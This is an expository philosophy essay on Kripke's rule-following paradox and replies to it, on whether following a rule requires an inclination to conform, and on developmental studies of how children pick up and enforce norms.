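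Warren's solution is to count only what people do in normal situations, which he defines without mentioning meaning. The woman must be clear-headed, not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and the air must be free of mind-altering chemicals. She means plus if, in these situations, she gives the sum overwhelmingly often, and the ratio of her other answers to sums tends towards zero as she answers more addition problems. This accounts for slips, but it is less clear what it implies about a man who forgets to carry when he is wide awake.

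The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Warren's definition still allows for a clear-headed woman who means some quus-like function but keeps mistakenly giving the sum. To exclude her, Warren would have to add that she means plus, which is what he set out to explain. He could reply that there is no such woman, because on his theory what she reliably does in normal situations determines what she means. But then he needs an independent reason for choosing those dispositions, and Guardo argues that dispositionalists don't have one. People have countless dispositions to use a given word, including some that lead to mistakes, and the theory has to explain why certain ones determine the word's meaning without presupposing that meaning. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (2025) argues from cases that what a speaker means can fail to match her dispositions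 even under Warren's conditions. Warren accepts that his answer to the first objection depends on his answer to this one.

Henry Jackman (2024) thinks Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each word to a disposition of its own. If what people mean depends on all their dispositions together, the man who answers 28 may still mean plus. For example, he might be disposed to take his answer back if somebody counted out the marbles in front of him, which would be a reason to treat 28 as a mistake.

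According to Kripke, almost all the objections to the dispositional view come down to a third, that a disposition determines what the woman will say, whereas the sceptic asked what she should say. Paul Horwich replies that plain facts often have normative consequences. If all human beings deserve respect, and Jones is a human being, then we ought to respect Jones. Similarly, if it is true that 68 + 57 = 125, and people ought to believe what is true, then the woman ought to believe that 68 + 57 = 125. This reply works if the sceptic is asking only for this general duty to believe the truth, but it doesn't answer him if he wants to know how what she meant could have guided her to 125.

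### The sceptical solution

If no candidate succeeds, it seems to follow that nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and it also defeats itself, since nobody could state it if it were true. What Kripke calls a straight solution would find the missing fact. The solution he attributes to Wittgenstein is a sceptical one, modelled on David Hume's treatment of causation. It concedes that there is no such fact and holds that our ordinary talk of meaning never needed one.

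On the view that Kripke calls classical realism, the sentence "She means plus by 'plus'" gets its meaning from its truth condition, the fact that must obtain for it to be true. Kripke's Wittgenstein abandons this view and asks instead under what conditions people may assert the sentence, and how asserting it is useful to them.

A community's members may say that a speaker means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the simple ones. When she gets a sum wrong, her mistake must still look like a slip in their procedure, such as forgetting to carry. An answer such as 5 for 68 + 57 is too bizarre to look like such a slip, and if she kept giving answers like it, they would stop saying that she means plus. She may say that she means plus when she feels confident about how to go on, though others can correct her. The practice is useful because people rely on one another's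 words. For example, a customer who hands over a slip marked "five red apples" needs a grocer who counts the same way.

Other members of the community check a speaker's answer to 68 + 57 by each doing the sum as they are inclined to and seeing whether she gets the same answer, not by taking a vote. This works only if their own inclinations agree. Kripke's Wittgenstein treats that agreement as a brute fact, because explaining it by saying that they have all grasped the same rule would bring back the kind of fact that the sceptic has ruled out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him as excluding explanations of every kind. This seems stronger than the argument requires, because an explanation based on similar brains and schooling needn't mention what anybody means.

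Kripke infers that if we consider one person in isolation, the notion of a rule that guides her "can have no substantive content". Considered this way, she has only her own inclinations. If she is inclined to answer 125, we could never say that she should have answered 5, or the other way round. Kripke still allows us to say that someone physically alone, such as Robinson Crusoe, follows rules, but when we do, we take him into our community and judge him as we judge one another. The explorer could therefore say that the islander follows a rule if he marks the evenings as she would, whatever his upbringing. Kripke is more permissive here than Malcolm. But the explorer couldn't claim that something about the islander alone makes him a rule-follower.

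### Whether a community does any better

Blackburn objects that a community is in the same position as a single person. Its members together have only finitely many dispositions, so everything they would ever say fits some quus-like function as well as it fits plus. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then whatever seems right to the whole community is right too. Boghossian similarly points out that a whole community can be disposed to make the same mistake. On objective meaning, Wright agrees that the community "ultimately fares no better" than someone with a private language.

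These objections count against Horwich, who thinks that people mean by a word whatever it means in their community, and that the community's dispositions determine this. They don't refute Kripke's Wittgenstein, because he never offers the community's dispositions as the missing fact. Kripke explicitly denies that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, the one nearly everyone would give.

Another of Boghossian's objections does apply to the sceptical solution. He thinks we could state conditions for asserting that somebody follows a rule without mentioning anyone else. The islander might call a notch wrong if, when he looked again, he no longer felt inclined to put it there. Blackburn similarly suggests that Crusoe could interact with his past self and the signs he used then. Kripke could answer that this only sets one of the islander's inclinations against another. But a disagreement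 between two people about a sum also sets one inclination against another. A community has many more inclinations, which usually agree, so it is harder for one member's odd inclination to pass for the right one. That looks like a difference of degree, while Kripke's claim about the isolated person needs a difference in kind.

The sceptical solution may also undermine itself, because the conditions for saying "She means plus" amount to a rule. People now say this of someone whose answers agree with theirs, but they may be following a rule that requires them, after the end of the year, to say it of people whose answers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an argument of this sort from Boghossian's work, and concludes that anyone who denies all facts about meaning has no right to assume that sentences about meaning have definite conditions of use.

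George Wilson replies that Kripke's Wittgenstein can reject the conclusion that nobody means anything, and accept only that no fact about a speaker sets in advance a standard for everything she will say. He can then still say that she means plus, and that this is true. Miller thinks the sceptic's challenge applies to this position too. A defender might say instead that people simply agree about when to assert that she means plus, and need nothing more. But this is open to Warren Goldfarb's objection that such conditions for assertion are essentially descriptive. They specify when people say that she means plus, but not whether people are right to say it.

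### McDowell's reply

Few philosophers accept Kripke's book as a reading of Wittgenstein. Verheggen says that early commentators rejected the interpretation almost unanimously. Baker and Hacker called the sceptic's position "conceptual nihilism", and thought it incredible that Wittgenstein, who found philosophical scepticism nonsensical, would make it central to his work. Kripke has had defenders, including Martin Kusch (2006). Many other philosophers soon decided that the sceptic's problem was worth solving, whether or not Wittgenstein had ever raised it.

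John McDowell thinks that Kripke missed the point of §201, where Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. In his view, the sceptic assumes that, whatever is in the woman's mind, she has to interpret it before it can favour 125 over 5. He can therefore always come up with a deviant interpretation, but this method fails if understanding "plus" doesn't consist in having an interpretation. Her teachers initiated her into the custom of adding, and she now acts as they trained her to. On this view, it is an ordinary fact that she means plus, and nobody needs a sceptical solution.

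McDowell's diagnosis fits the inner instructions and mental pictures very well. But someone could agree that the woman doesn't interpret anything and still ask what makes 125 right for her and 5 wrong. McDowell can answer that adding is a custom whose rules require 125. This is true, but it assumes that rules can require things, which is what the sceptic made puzzling. McDowell thinks it is part of the confusion to want an explanation that doesn't assume this.

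In 2007, Wright drew a bleaker conclusion about the most basic uses of language. He argued that if a speaker doesn't reason from a rule to what it requires in these cases, she isn't really guided by anything. Miller disagrees. The November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote describes the answer in his 2024 book, which is that a person with the right training applies the rule directly, without inference. For Miller, it is a basic fact about her that she intends to add and not to quadd. He also thinks her training was almost certain to succeed because of general facts about human nature, including what Wittgenstein calls agreement in form of life. So on his account, shared natural reactions help explain how she could learn to add, but they don't make 125 the right answer.

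Verheggen also rejects attempts to explain meaning in more basic terms, but she thinks philosophers can still say what meaning requires. Drawing on Donald Davidson, she argues that people's words have standards of correctness only if those people are aware that they might be mistaken, and that they can get this awareness only by talking with others about a world they share. The speakers don't have to use words in the same way. Two people who had different names for the same animals could meet this condition by arguing about which animal had just run past, without belonging to a common practice.

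## Whether following a rule requires an inclination to conform

Verheggen's two speakers have to talk to each other, but they never have to use words in the same way. Some readers of Wittgenstein and Kripke ask for more than this, and hold that nobody can follow a rule without an inclination to go on as other people do. Their reasons fit together roughly like this:

1. Examples and formulas do not fix the next step.
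2. A step can be correct only if there is a gap between what seems right to the person taking it and what is right.
3. A learner's own dispositions supply no such gap.
4. Agreement with other people, and their corrections, do supply it.
5. So following a rule requires an inclination to join in with others.

Premises 1 and 2 don't mention any inclination. The usual support for premise 1 is Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, and premise 2 comes from his remark that thinking one is following a rule is not following it. In premise 3 the learner already has natural reactions, which she probably shares with her neighbours, but the claim is that even a strong inclination to write 1002 doesn't yet give her anything to be wrong about. Premise 4 adds both shared reactions and correction. Learners who share natural reactions can agree without taking any interest in one another, whereas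 corrections help only a learner who is answerable to them. The phrase "an inclination to join in with others" sounds like the conformity that Asch produced, which none of the premises is about.

The argument shifts from one sense of the inclination to another, so its conclusion doesn't follow. We could repair it by showing that conformity produces the agreement and the corrections in premise 4, or by reading the conclusion as a claim about answerability.

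### Creatures that imitate and censure

The first repair needs an account in which conformity comes first and norms grow out of it. Haugeland (1982) gives one in *Heidegger on Being a Person*, as part of an unorthodox reading of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He imagines a community of creatures that are conformists by nature, who imitate their neighbours and censure any who behave differently. For this they need to perceive differences in behaviour and to be able to change one another's dispositions more or less permanently, as punishment does, but they don't need thought, reasoning or language.

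Over time the creatures' dispositions cluster, much as sociable grazing animals form herds. Conformism determines that there will be clusters, with few if any strays between them, but not how many there will be or where they will lie. The clusters outlast the individuals because the young pick up their dispositions from the old. Haugeland calls the clusters norms because the others censure a creature whose behaviour falls outside them, which makes that behaviour unacceptable as well as unusual. He distinguishes these norms, which needn't benefit anybody, from conventions as David Lewis understood them, which last because each person does better by going along with what the others already do.

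Such norms can be intricate. Suppose nobody had ever written down the rules of chess, and people learned the game only through imitation and censure. To keep the king to one square at a time, the censors would have to respond differently depending on which piece was the king and what counted as a square and a move. Their norms about check and castling would involve the same king. Haugeland thinks tools get their proper uses from sets of connected norms like these. Gouging graffiti into a wall with a screwdriver is misuse, however well it works, but nothing an ape does with a stick could be misuse.

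A chess player in this community may feel that moving the king two squares is fine and find that the others censure him for it, so there is a kind of gap between what seems right and what is right. But it is less clear that the player treats their censure as bearing on whether he was right. Haugeland also imagines a community whose members are beehives. When a bee visits a forbidden flower, the other hives sting her sisters, and by a quirk of physiology this suppresses whatever bees in her hive were recently doing. Because the hive as a whole is punished and changes its behaviour, Haugeland counts the visit as the hive's behaviour and not the bee's. The hive can change in this way without regarding the visit as a mistake.

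He does add something closer to answerability. Each conformist is disposed to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and separately disposed to censure anyone who fails to. Because the two dispositions are separate, a conformist can also censure its own failures.

Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that neither regularities nor sanctions can explain what makes behaviour correct. Past behaviour fits many regularities, so pointing to "the" regularity doesn't settle whether a new move departs from it. Past sanctions likewise fit many norms. Suppose chess players have censured every two-square king move so far, but have only ever played on dry land. Their censures fit a norm that the king moves one square at a time, and also a norm that drops this limit at sea.

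Sanctions can also be mistaken. A woman in a Havana queue might come back from the shade to take her rightful place, and a man might shout at her for pushing in. If censure were enough to make behaviour wrong, she would have done something wrong. It seems much more natural to say that he shouldn't have shouted. But then we are judging whether the sanction was correct, so we can't use sanctions to explain what correctness is. Haugeland could reply that the man is the one deviating, because the rest of the queue would censure him. That reply handles the case where one person is mistaken, but not the case where everyone in the queue shouts at her.

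Brandom's own account uses normative terms from the start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, what a speaker means depends on what her utterance commits her to and what would entitle her to make it, and these commitments and entitlements come from people's attitudes to one another. Iron reliably rusts in the rain and a person reliably says that it is raining, but only the person has committed herself to anything. The entry also objects that a pattern of commitments, described without mentioning what anyone means, may fit more than one interpretation of the speaker's words, just as a pattern of behaviour does. Even if Brandom can't solve this problem, his objection to sanctions holds and makes the first repair look unpromising, because conformity and punishment don't seem to explain correctness unless the explanation already assumes some standard of correctness.

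### Whether one person alone can be wrong

According to Premise 3, a learner's own dispositions leave no room for error. Pettit defends a version of this premise in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* with a thought experiment about humanoids who are like us except that they don't yet follow rules. He asks which ordinary human practices would lead them to start.

First he gives the humanoids a sensitivity to patterns, which many animals share. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors responds to them as alike, whatever their colour. But it attends only to particular doors and not to triangularity as such, so it can't set out to track triangularity. The humanoids get further because they act together. They can't plan to hunt a certain kind of animal unless they each have the kind in mind and assume that the others do too. They come to use the word "tigroo" for one such kind.

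Suppose one humanoid now says "tigroo" and another, looking at the same animal, won't. Pettit says that nothing in the story so far would stop them from giving up on the hunt and walking away. Each could perhaps try to follow a private rule of saying "tigroo" only when there is a tigroo. But the disposition that prompts her to say it would also be the only thing that determines whether the animal is one. So she couldn't fail, and Pettit thinks that a person trying to follow a rule must be able to see that she might fail.

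In a footnote, Pettit allows for an exception. A humanoid might notice over time that her responses vary, work out what sometimes interferes with them, and try to track whatever shows up when nothing interferes. He calls this conceivable but hardly likely. Even so, it means premise 3 is false as a claim about what is possible, because a person can set some of her dispositions against others. The solitary islander who filled in his misplaced notch may have been doing this.

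People can also discover their mistakes through experience. Pettit points out that most of the time we follow rules out of habit, and take conscious control only when something seems wrong, like a cowboy who lets the cattle follow their noses until one of them strays. Somebody who has unthinkingly taken a pepper for a tomato will find out when he bites into it, even if nobody else is there. Pettit isn't using this example to defend solitary rule-followers, though, and he thinks that only creatures that are also capable of conscious effort can follow rules out of habit.

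There may also be room for error at a much earlier stage. A child might learn to count by twos by listening to other people, before she learns to add. She gets to 40, says 42, and is puzzled when somebody asks whether she should have said 43. She has no rule to cite, and might not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, thinks we can take the child at her word. The child regards 42 as appropriate to the numbers she has already said, and she can do so without first recognising a rule that requires it. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity.

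Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. The training explains why the parrot says "green" and not "grün", but not why it also says "green" when it sees a green apple, if it was trained only on green things that were inedible. The parrot does that because it has an innate tendency to go on from the training in one way and not in others. The child says 42 because of the same kind of tendency, but unlike the parrot, she also takes what she says to be appropriate.

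On this view, a woman means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and, each time, to take her answer as appropriate given how she has used the word before. If she forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57, she hasn't done what she was disposed to regard as appropriate. For Ginsborg, this is enough to make the answer a mistake. Ginsborg uses our common nature to explain why children mostly go on alike, but 115 would be a mistake by the woman's own standards even if no one shared her reactions. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg says that the pupil who writes 1004 also goes wrong in a primitive sense, in that he fails to accord with what he did before, whatever rule he or his teacher had in mind.

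This is harder to say about the man who answers 28 to 19 + 19 if he always feels that he has added properly. He seems disposed to regard 28 as appropriate, which would make it correct for him. In her 2011 paper, Ginsborg assumes that a dispositional theory can handle habitual mistakes, and refers to her defence of this elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that she can rely on dispositions here, since the theories it examines, including Warren's, haven't solved the problem.

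Ruth Millikan locates the standard in biology, so it does not depend on a community or on anyone's sense of what is appropriate. Her example in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how their image moves across its eye. Its past turns fit many rules, one of which might differ from the useful rule only at angles that no hoverfly has ever turned through. Millikan replies that earlier males found mates because they conformed to the useful rule, and that what the other rule requires at those untried angles plays no part in explaining their success. The fly's equipment therefore has the function of conforming to the useful rule, and a male that turns the wrong way fails by this standard even if there are no other hoverflies around. She extends the account to people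 through the functions of our learning mechanisms, which can give a person purposes that none of her ancestors had.

In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit separates two problems. The first is what determines right and wrong. If somebody takes a fight for a game, why is this an error, rather than a sign that by "game" she means "game or fight"? This problem arises for any simple animal or robot that represents the world. The second is how right and wrong could guide an agent who wants to get things right. Millikan's theory, if it works, solves the first problem for a creature on its own, but it doesn't obviously solve the second. A hoverfly, for example, can miss its target, but it presumably can't take itself to have missed. The second problem matters more for following a rule as opposed to matching it, and it is here that the humanoid who learns what interferes with her own judgements poses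 a challenge to premise 3.

### What teaching adds

The humanoids who disagreed about the tigroo walked away because neither had a reason to think that they were tracking the same thing. Pettit thinks that teaching changes this. People pass on skills such as finding edible plants by working alongside learners and bringing them up to standard, not just by hoping that the young will copy them. Anyone who takes part in this has to assume, at least in how she acts, that there is a common pattern to learn and that competent people can generally recognise it. When two competent humanoids now disagree, they can't ignore the disagreement, because one of them must have missed something.

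They then look for a hindrance on either side, such as being too far away or having poor eyesight. If they find nothing obvious, the easiest check is to ask other people, and someone who finds herself in the minority will usually correct herself. Over time the humanoids learn what kinds of thing cause errors, and they can then identify an error without checking what the majority thinks. Some disagreements never end. Pettit suggests that the parties may set such a case aside, or each go on believing that the other is subject to some unknown hindrance, or conclude that the word is vague in that case, as "bald" is.

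Pettit's humanoids defer to a majority because most people's agreement is good evidence about a property that everyone is trying to track. This looks very much like conformity, but Pettit denies that they do it for social ease or coordination. Participants in Asch's experiment who began to doubt their own eyes were behaving like the humanoids, unlike those who still saw which line matched but named another. Pettit thinks the majority is bound to be right only where usage is more or less arbitrary, as with whether a telephone booth counts as a box.

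On this account, premise 4 relies on both shared natural reactions and answerability. The humanoids need similar sensitivities, or teaching would fail, and they need to treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, but they don't need an inclination to conform.

Some philosophers suspect that Pettit's genealogy is circular because it presupposes the rule-following it should explain. Pettit mentions a suggestion of this kind by Alexander Miller, and his essay is partly a reply. He answers that the humanoids needn't reflect on the assumptions behind teaching and need only act as those assumptions, if true, would require. This keeps explicit thoughts about rules out of the explanation. But Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes the common pattern tigroos, and not tigroos up to the end of the year and some other animal afterwards. Pettit's answer depends on how the humanoids would be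 disposed to go on once they had corrected for hindrances, so, as with Warren's normal situations, we need to know what counts as a hindrance. For Pettit it is whatever best explains a disagreement between people who are tracking the same pattern, so if everyone agreed about a creature, no hindrance would be revealed.

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Stephen Turner raises a more general doubt about agreement. Social theorists often explain why people behave alike by saying that they share a practice, as if the same hidden thing were inside each of them. Turner asks how the same thing could have got into them all. A learner sees only what other people do and how they respond to her, and people with different histories can end up behaving alike out of different habits. In a Havana queue, for instance, one woman might remember only the person ahead of her, while another also remembers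 whom the person ahead of her is behind. The two women would behave alike until the person ahead of each left without telling anyone, and then only the second would know whom to follow.

Turner's argument counts against the view that teachers hand over a finished rule, but it is weaker against the accounts above. For Ginsborg, the child's training never contained the step to 42, which came from a tendency the child was born with. Pettit compares his humanoids with friends who know a route across a mountain park although none could draw or describe it. Each friend usually goes the right way from one landmark to the next, and when one goes wrong the others are likely to notice. They don't need identical habits to do this. But Turner is right that agreement so far doesn't guarantee agreement in the next case, especially for a norm like the Havana queue, which human nature doesn't settle. So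 people have to keep correcting one another even after a norm has taken hold.

### Four test cases

Conformity can be present, and even enforced, without anybody following a rule. When cattle go through a gap in a fence, each simply following the animal in front, they conform but have no norm, even for Haugeland, who says that imitation without censure isn't enough. If they also butt any animal that turns back, they have a norm by his account, but it is hard to see what would make them followers of it. The butting may only change what an animal does next time. The cattle don't seem to regard going through the gap as appropriate, the way Ginsborg's child regards 42, and unlike Pettit's humanoids they have no pattern in mind that they are trying to get right. This doesn't refute the claim that rule-followers need to be conformists, since that claim is about what is necessary, not what is sufficient.

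A whole group can misapply its own norm. Suppose everyone in the square believes that a man in a hat arrived before a woman in blue, when he arrived after her. If they all insist on letting him in first, they are wrong by their own standard, and a photograph could convince them of it. Haugeland's account leaves no room for this mistake, because it treats a norm as just the cluster of dispositions that the group enforces. His account seems right if everyone in Havana comes to queue differently, since the norm itself has then changed.

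Colours leave more room for common error. Pettit accepts that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to competent observers in ideal conditions, but he doesn't think any actual group can be sure its conditions are ideal. He cites a recent suggestion that violet appears in paintings only from the 1860s because earlier generations missed the colour, and people became more sensitive to it as they evolved. This explanation is open to doubt, because chemists were starting to make good violet pigments at about the same time. But it is coherent, and if it were true, everybody would once have been wrong about violet, and joining in with others would not have corrected the error.

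A lone mathematician can be right when everyone else is wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. The mistake was there before Heawood told anyone about it, and a stronger inclination to agree with his colleagues would only have made him less likely to find it. He also described a map on which Kempe's method failed, so others could check, and Kempe conceded. For the humanoids, too, the majority's view is only evidence of what is correct, and sometimes the hindrance affects the majority.

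Heawood did agree with the mathematicians he was correcting on a great deal, including which regions touch, what counts as using the same colour twice, and how one step of a proof bears on the next. If his reactions had differed from theirs throughout, they would have been in the position of the teacher whose pupil writes 1004, and he could not have shown them the mistake. His case therefore fits the idea that a practice rests on wide agreement in reactions, but not the idea that a person must agree with others, or want to, on the particular point in question.

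The last case is a man who fully understands a norm and breaks it. He arrives at the cheese counter, asks who is last, works out that there are nine people ahead of him, then slips in behind the second while the others are looking away. To do this he has to know how the queue works. If somebody challenges him, he may admit that he pushed in and add that he doesn't care. He has little inclination to do as the others do. But he treats the correction as bearing on whether he was right, since he agrees that he wasn't, so answerability in this sense doesn't include being willing to change.

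This man isn't following the norm when he pushes in. He understood what was correct and could have done it, but he lacked a motive. Ginsborg makes a similar distinction for language, pointing out that somebody can have a good reason to use a word incorrectly. Even Haugeland's conformists can break with a norm. People have many roles with conflicting demands, so a priest in love may decide to leave the priesthood. He doesn't appeal to any standard outside the roles he already has, and Haugeland thinks none exists, but choosing between those roles takes more than a tendency to be like his neighbours.

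### The conclusion that survives

The argument doesn't establish that following a rule requires conformity. The cattle conform but don't follow a rule. Heawood was right without conforming, and the man at the cheese counter shows that a person can know what a norm requires without wanting to go along with it. The man could also decide to wait his turn because he is afraid of a scene, or because he thinks queues are fair. If he let the norm guide him because he thinks queues are fair, he would be following it, and he needn't be moved by the fact that others do the same.

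A better conclusion is that following a rule requires answerability. To follow a rule, as opposed to matching it, a person must treat some things as showing that she got it wrong. In arithmetic, these can include a second attempt, counting out marbles, or what other people say. Other people are usually her best check, and Pettit makes it plausible that creatures like us would hardly have come to follow rules without teaching one another. But he also admits that a solitary rule-follower is conceivable, so this is a claim about how rule-following is likely to arise, which is weaker than the "requires" in the original conclusion.

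With social norms the claim can be stronger. The right place in a Havana queue depends partly on what the people there are generally prepared to accept, so anyone trying to get it right must treat some of their reactions as relevant. Someone joining the queue can still think that a particular person, or everyone in the square that morning, has made a mistake, but she would base that judgment on what they do on other days or on who arrived when.

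This is weaker than the view that having a first language depends on meaning by one's words what some community means by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Verheggen, calls that view communitarian. The weaker claim is compatible with Verheggen's own interpersonalist view, which requires communication but not shared usage, but it doesn't prove her view, because the pepper and the marbles provide correction without communication.

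A learner who lacks shared natural reactions could still follow rules of her own, but she would have great difficulty picking up other people's norms from a few examples. Ginsborg describes an abnormal child who says 43 after 40 as naturally as others say 42, and another who uses "green" normally except that she withholds it from green spoons and applies it to blue ones. Ginsborg thinks our intuition for 42 outweighs the first child's for 43, although she accepts that no neutral principle would settle the matter. The first child would need to be told that 43 was wrong, and perhaps be told again at 83. If she took each correction seriously, she could come closer to counting as other people do, though no number of corrections would guarantee that her next step matched theirs.

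## How children pick up norms

Ginsborg's child who says 43 after 40, Wittgenstein's pupil and Pettit's humanoids are all imaginary. Developmental psychologists have studied how real children pick up a new practice and what they do when somebody else gets it wrong. In many of their experiments, a hand puppet plays a newcomer who makes mistakes.

### Correcting a puppet

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. An adult showed each child how to play simple games. In one, which she called "daxing", she used a wooden bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. She also tipped the board so the block slid in, but treated this as an accident. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control tasks, the adult presented both actions as equally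 possible and named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

The three-year-olds often objected when Max got the game wrong, with remarks like "No! It does not go like this!" They rarely objected to the same action in the control tasks, so they weren't just expressing a preference for the bat. The two-year-olds also protested more when Max made a mistake, but mainly by telling him what to do, without words like "right" or "wrong".

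In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which one building block served as a die. Max always built something with the blocks instead of playing, but sometimes he had first said he would play too, and sometimes that he would rather build. The children protested much more when he had said he would play. They seem to have understood that the rules applied to Max only if he was playing. Similarly, someone who walks up to the money exchange in Havana to ask the time hasn't jumped the queue.

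Of the three senses of an inclination to conform, these results come closest to supporting answerability. The children treated Max's move as incorrect and expected him to do something about it. But they were correcting someone else, and the experiments didn't test whether they would accept a correction to their own play. The results also don't support conformity in the narrower sense, because nobody tried to get the children to play differently.

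Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much this method can reveal about children's early understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that the norms in children's play in natural settings are negotiable and vary with the situation. On this account, children begin to grasp norms in their first year, as a practical skill, by taking part. The adult in the daxing experiments had also named the game and shown the children what counted as a mistake. The experiments are therefore good evidence that three-year-olds enforce norms that someone has taught them, but not that they can pick up an unstated one.

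In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught infants a simple game-like action and found that the infants corrected people who did something else. The researchers suggest that infants of this age may be enforcing how "we" do things, and that children begin to enforce norms as binding on anyone only around their third birthday.

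### A norm from a single action

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested whether children infer norms without being taught them. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, an adult found some junk on the child's chair and threw it into a trash bag. Later, an adult rummaged in the bag, laughed in surprise at what she found, and did something pointless with it, such as pulling a piece of bark towards her with a hooked branch. For a third of the children, she first made eye contact and said "Look!" Another third watched a stranger at the next table do the same thing on purpose without addressing them. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" Then the puppet came back and moved the object in a different way.

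Each child watched four such scenes, so the highest possible protest score was 4. The average was 0.94 after the demonstration for the child's benefit, 0.81 after the stranger's intentional action, and 0.19 after the accident. In the first experiment, where the adult took the objects out of her own bag, the averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38. In both experiments, children protested more when the adult acted on purpose than when she acted by accident, but whether she was addressing the child made no significant difference.

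Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see norms where there are none. The stranger had no rule in mind and wasn't showing anybody how to do anything. But even after her intentional action with the junk, the children protested in only about one scene in five. Schmidt and colleagues call the rates rather low and suggest that some children were too shy to intervene. They also counted as protest some responses that a child could give without thinking the puppet had done anything wrong, such as telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently, or demonstrating the first action and saying "Like this!" The contrast with the accident makes it less likely that the children just enjoyed correcting a puppet, but it doesn't show that every protest expressed a norm.

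This is the best evidence in these experiments for shared natural reactions. The children took part separately, so they couldn't copy one another, and no adult had told them that the action was right. Some of them still went from "she did it this way" to something like "this is how it's done". The tendency may take time to develop, since according to Schmidt, children under three don't seem to infer a general norm so quickly and may need more support or verbal instruction.

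### Giving up a method that works

In *Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers*, Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014) tested directly for conformity in the narrower sense. They compared 18 two-year-old children with 12 chimpanzees and 12 orangutans. Each participant had a box with three coloured sections and learned by trial and error that dropping a ball into one of them produced a treat, chocolate for the children and peanuts for the apes. This phase ended once the participant chose that section in 8 out of 10 consecutive trials. The participant then watched three familiar peers, one after another, use a different section and get a treat every time. Finally, the participant got three balls, and all three sections now produced treats.

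Haun and colleagues scored each participant from −3 to 3 by subtracting the number of times they stayed with the old section from the number of times they switched to the peers' section. If the peers had no effect, participants should have stayed with the old section for 80% of the balls, or 2.4 out of 3. Splitting the remaining 0.6 equally between the other two sections gives 0.3 switches to the peers' section and an expected score of −2.1. The chimpanzees averaged −2.25 and the orangutans −2.17, both close to the score expected without peer influence. The children averaged 0.83. With the first ball, 12 of the 18 children switched, compared with 2 of the 12 chimpanzees and 2 of the 12 orangutans.

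The peers had also shown the children that a second section worked, so some may have switched just to try it. A follow-up with 72 two-year-olds helps separate this from social influence. When the peers stayed in the room, the average score was 1.0, and when they left before the child's turn, it was −0.31. The children had received the same information in both cases, so the difference suggests that they partly wanted to match the peers who were watching. The effect was fairly small, though. Even with the peers gone, the children switched more often than expected from the −2.1 baseline, perhaps because they were curious or because they took the peers' choice as evidence, as Pettit's humanoids do.

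One peer influenced the two-year-olds as much as three did. Adults conform more when more people demonstrate, so the children don't seem to have been responding to a majority as such. The comparison with apes also has limits. Haun and colleagues acknowledge that apes may be more reluctant to change any habit, and that chimpanzees in an earlier study did follow the majority when learning an entirely new task.

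A child who copies one person may only want to please that person. *Sometimes, Even 3-Year-Olds Just Want to Fit In With the Group* (Neuroscience News) describes a Duke University study that tried to separate this motive from a wish to follow the group. The researchers invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. The children were more willing to change their choices when someone presented an alternative as what people do at these parties than when they gave it as a personal preference.

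Haun's experiments support the narrower sense of the inclination, conformity, but they don't show that conformity produces rule-following. Nobody corrected the children who stayed with their old section, and nothing suggests that those who switched thought their first method was wrong.

### Copying what is unnecessary

Over-imitation is copying actions that play no causal part in reaching a goal. For example, if an adult taps the lid of a transparent box with a stick, then opens a door in its side and takes out a toy, children often tap the lid too, even though the tapping visibly does nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes that researchers first observed this in three- and four-year-olds and later found it in adults and across cultures, but haven't found it in other primates. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out a step once they identify it as irrelevant,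 and go straight for the reward.

One explanation is that the children are confused about what causes what. Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011) defend a version of this in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, arguing that a child who sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object automatically takes every step to be causally important. This would usually be a good way to learn. When a device's workings are hidden, assuming that each step matters is ordinary causal learning, and it leads to mistakes only when some steps have no effect.

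The main alternative is that children think the extra step is part of how one does the task. Ben Kenward's *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012) tested this with 48 children aged three and five. The children and a puppet watched an adult perform tasks that included an unnecessary action. When the puppet left it out, most of the children protested, and some used normative language. They protested even after the puppet had reached the goal, when they could see that the extra step wasn't needed, so a mistaken belief about causes doesn't easily explain their reaction.

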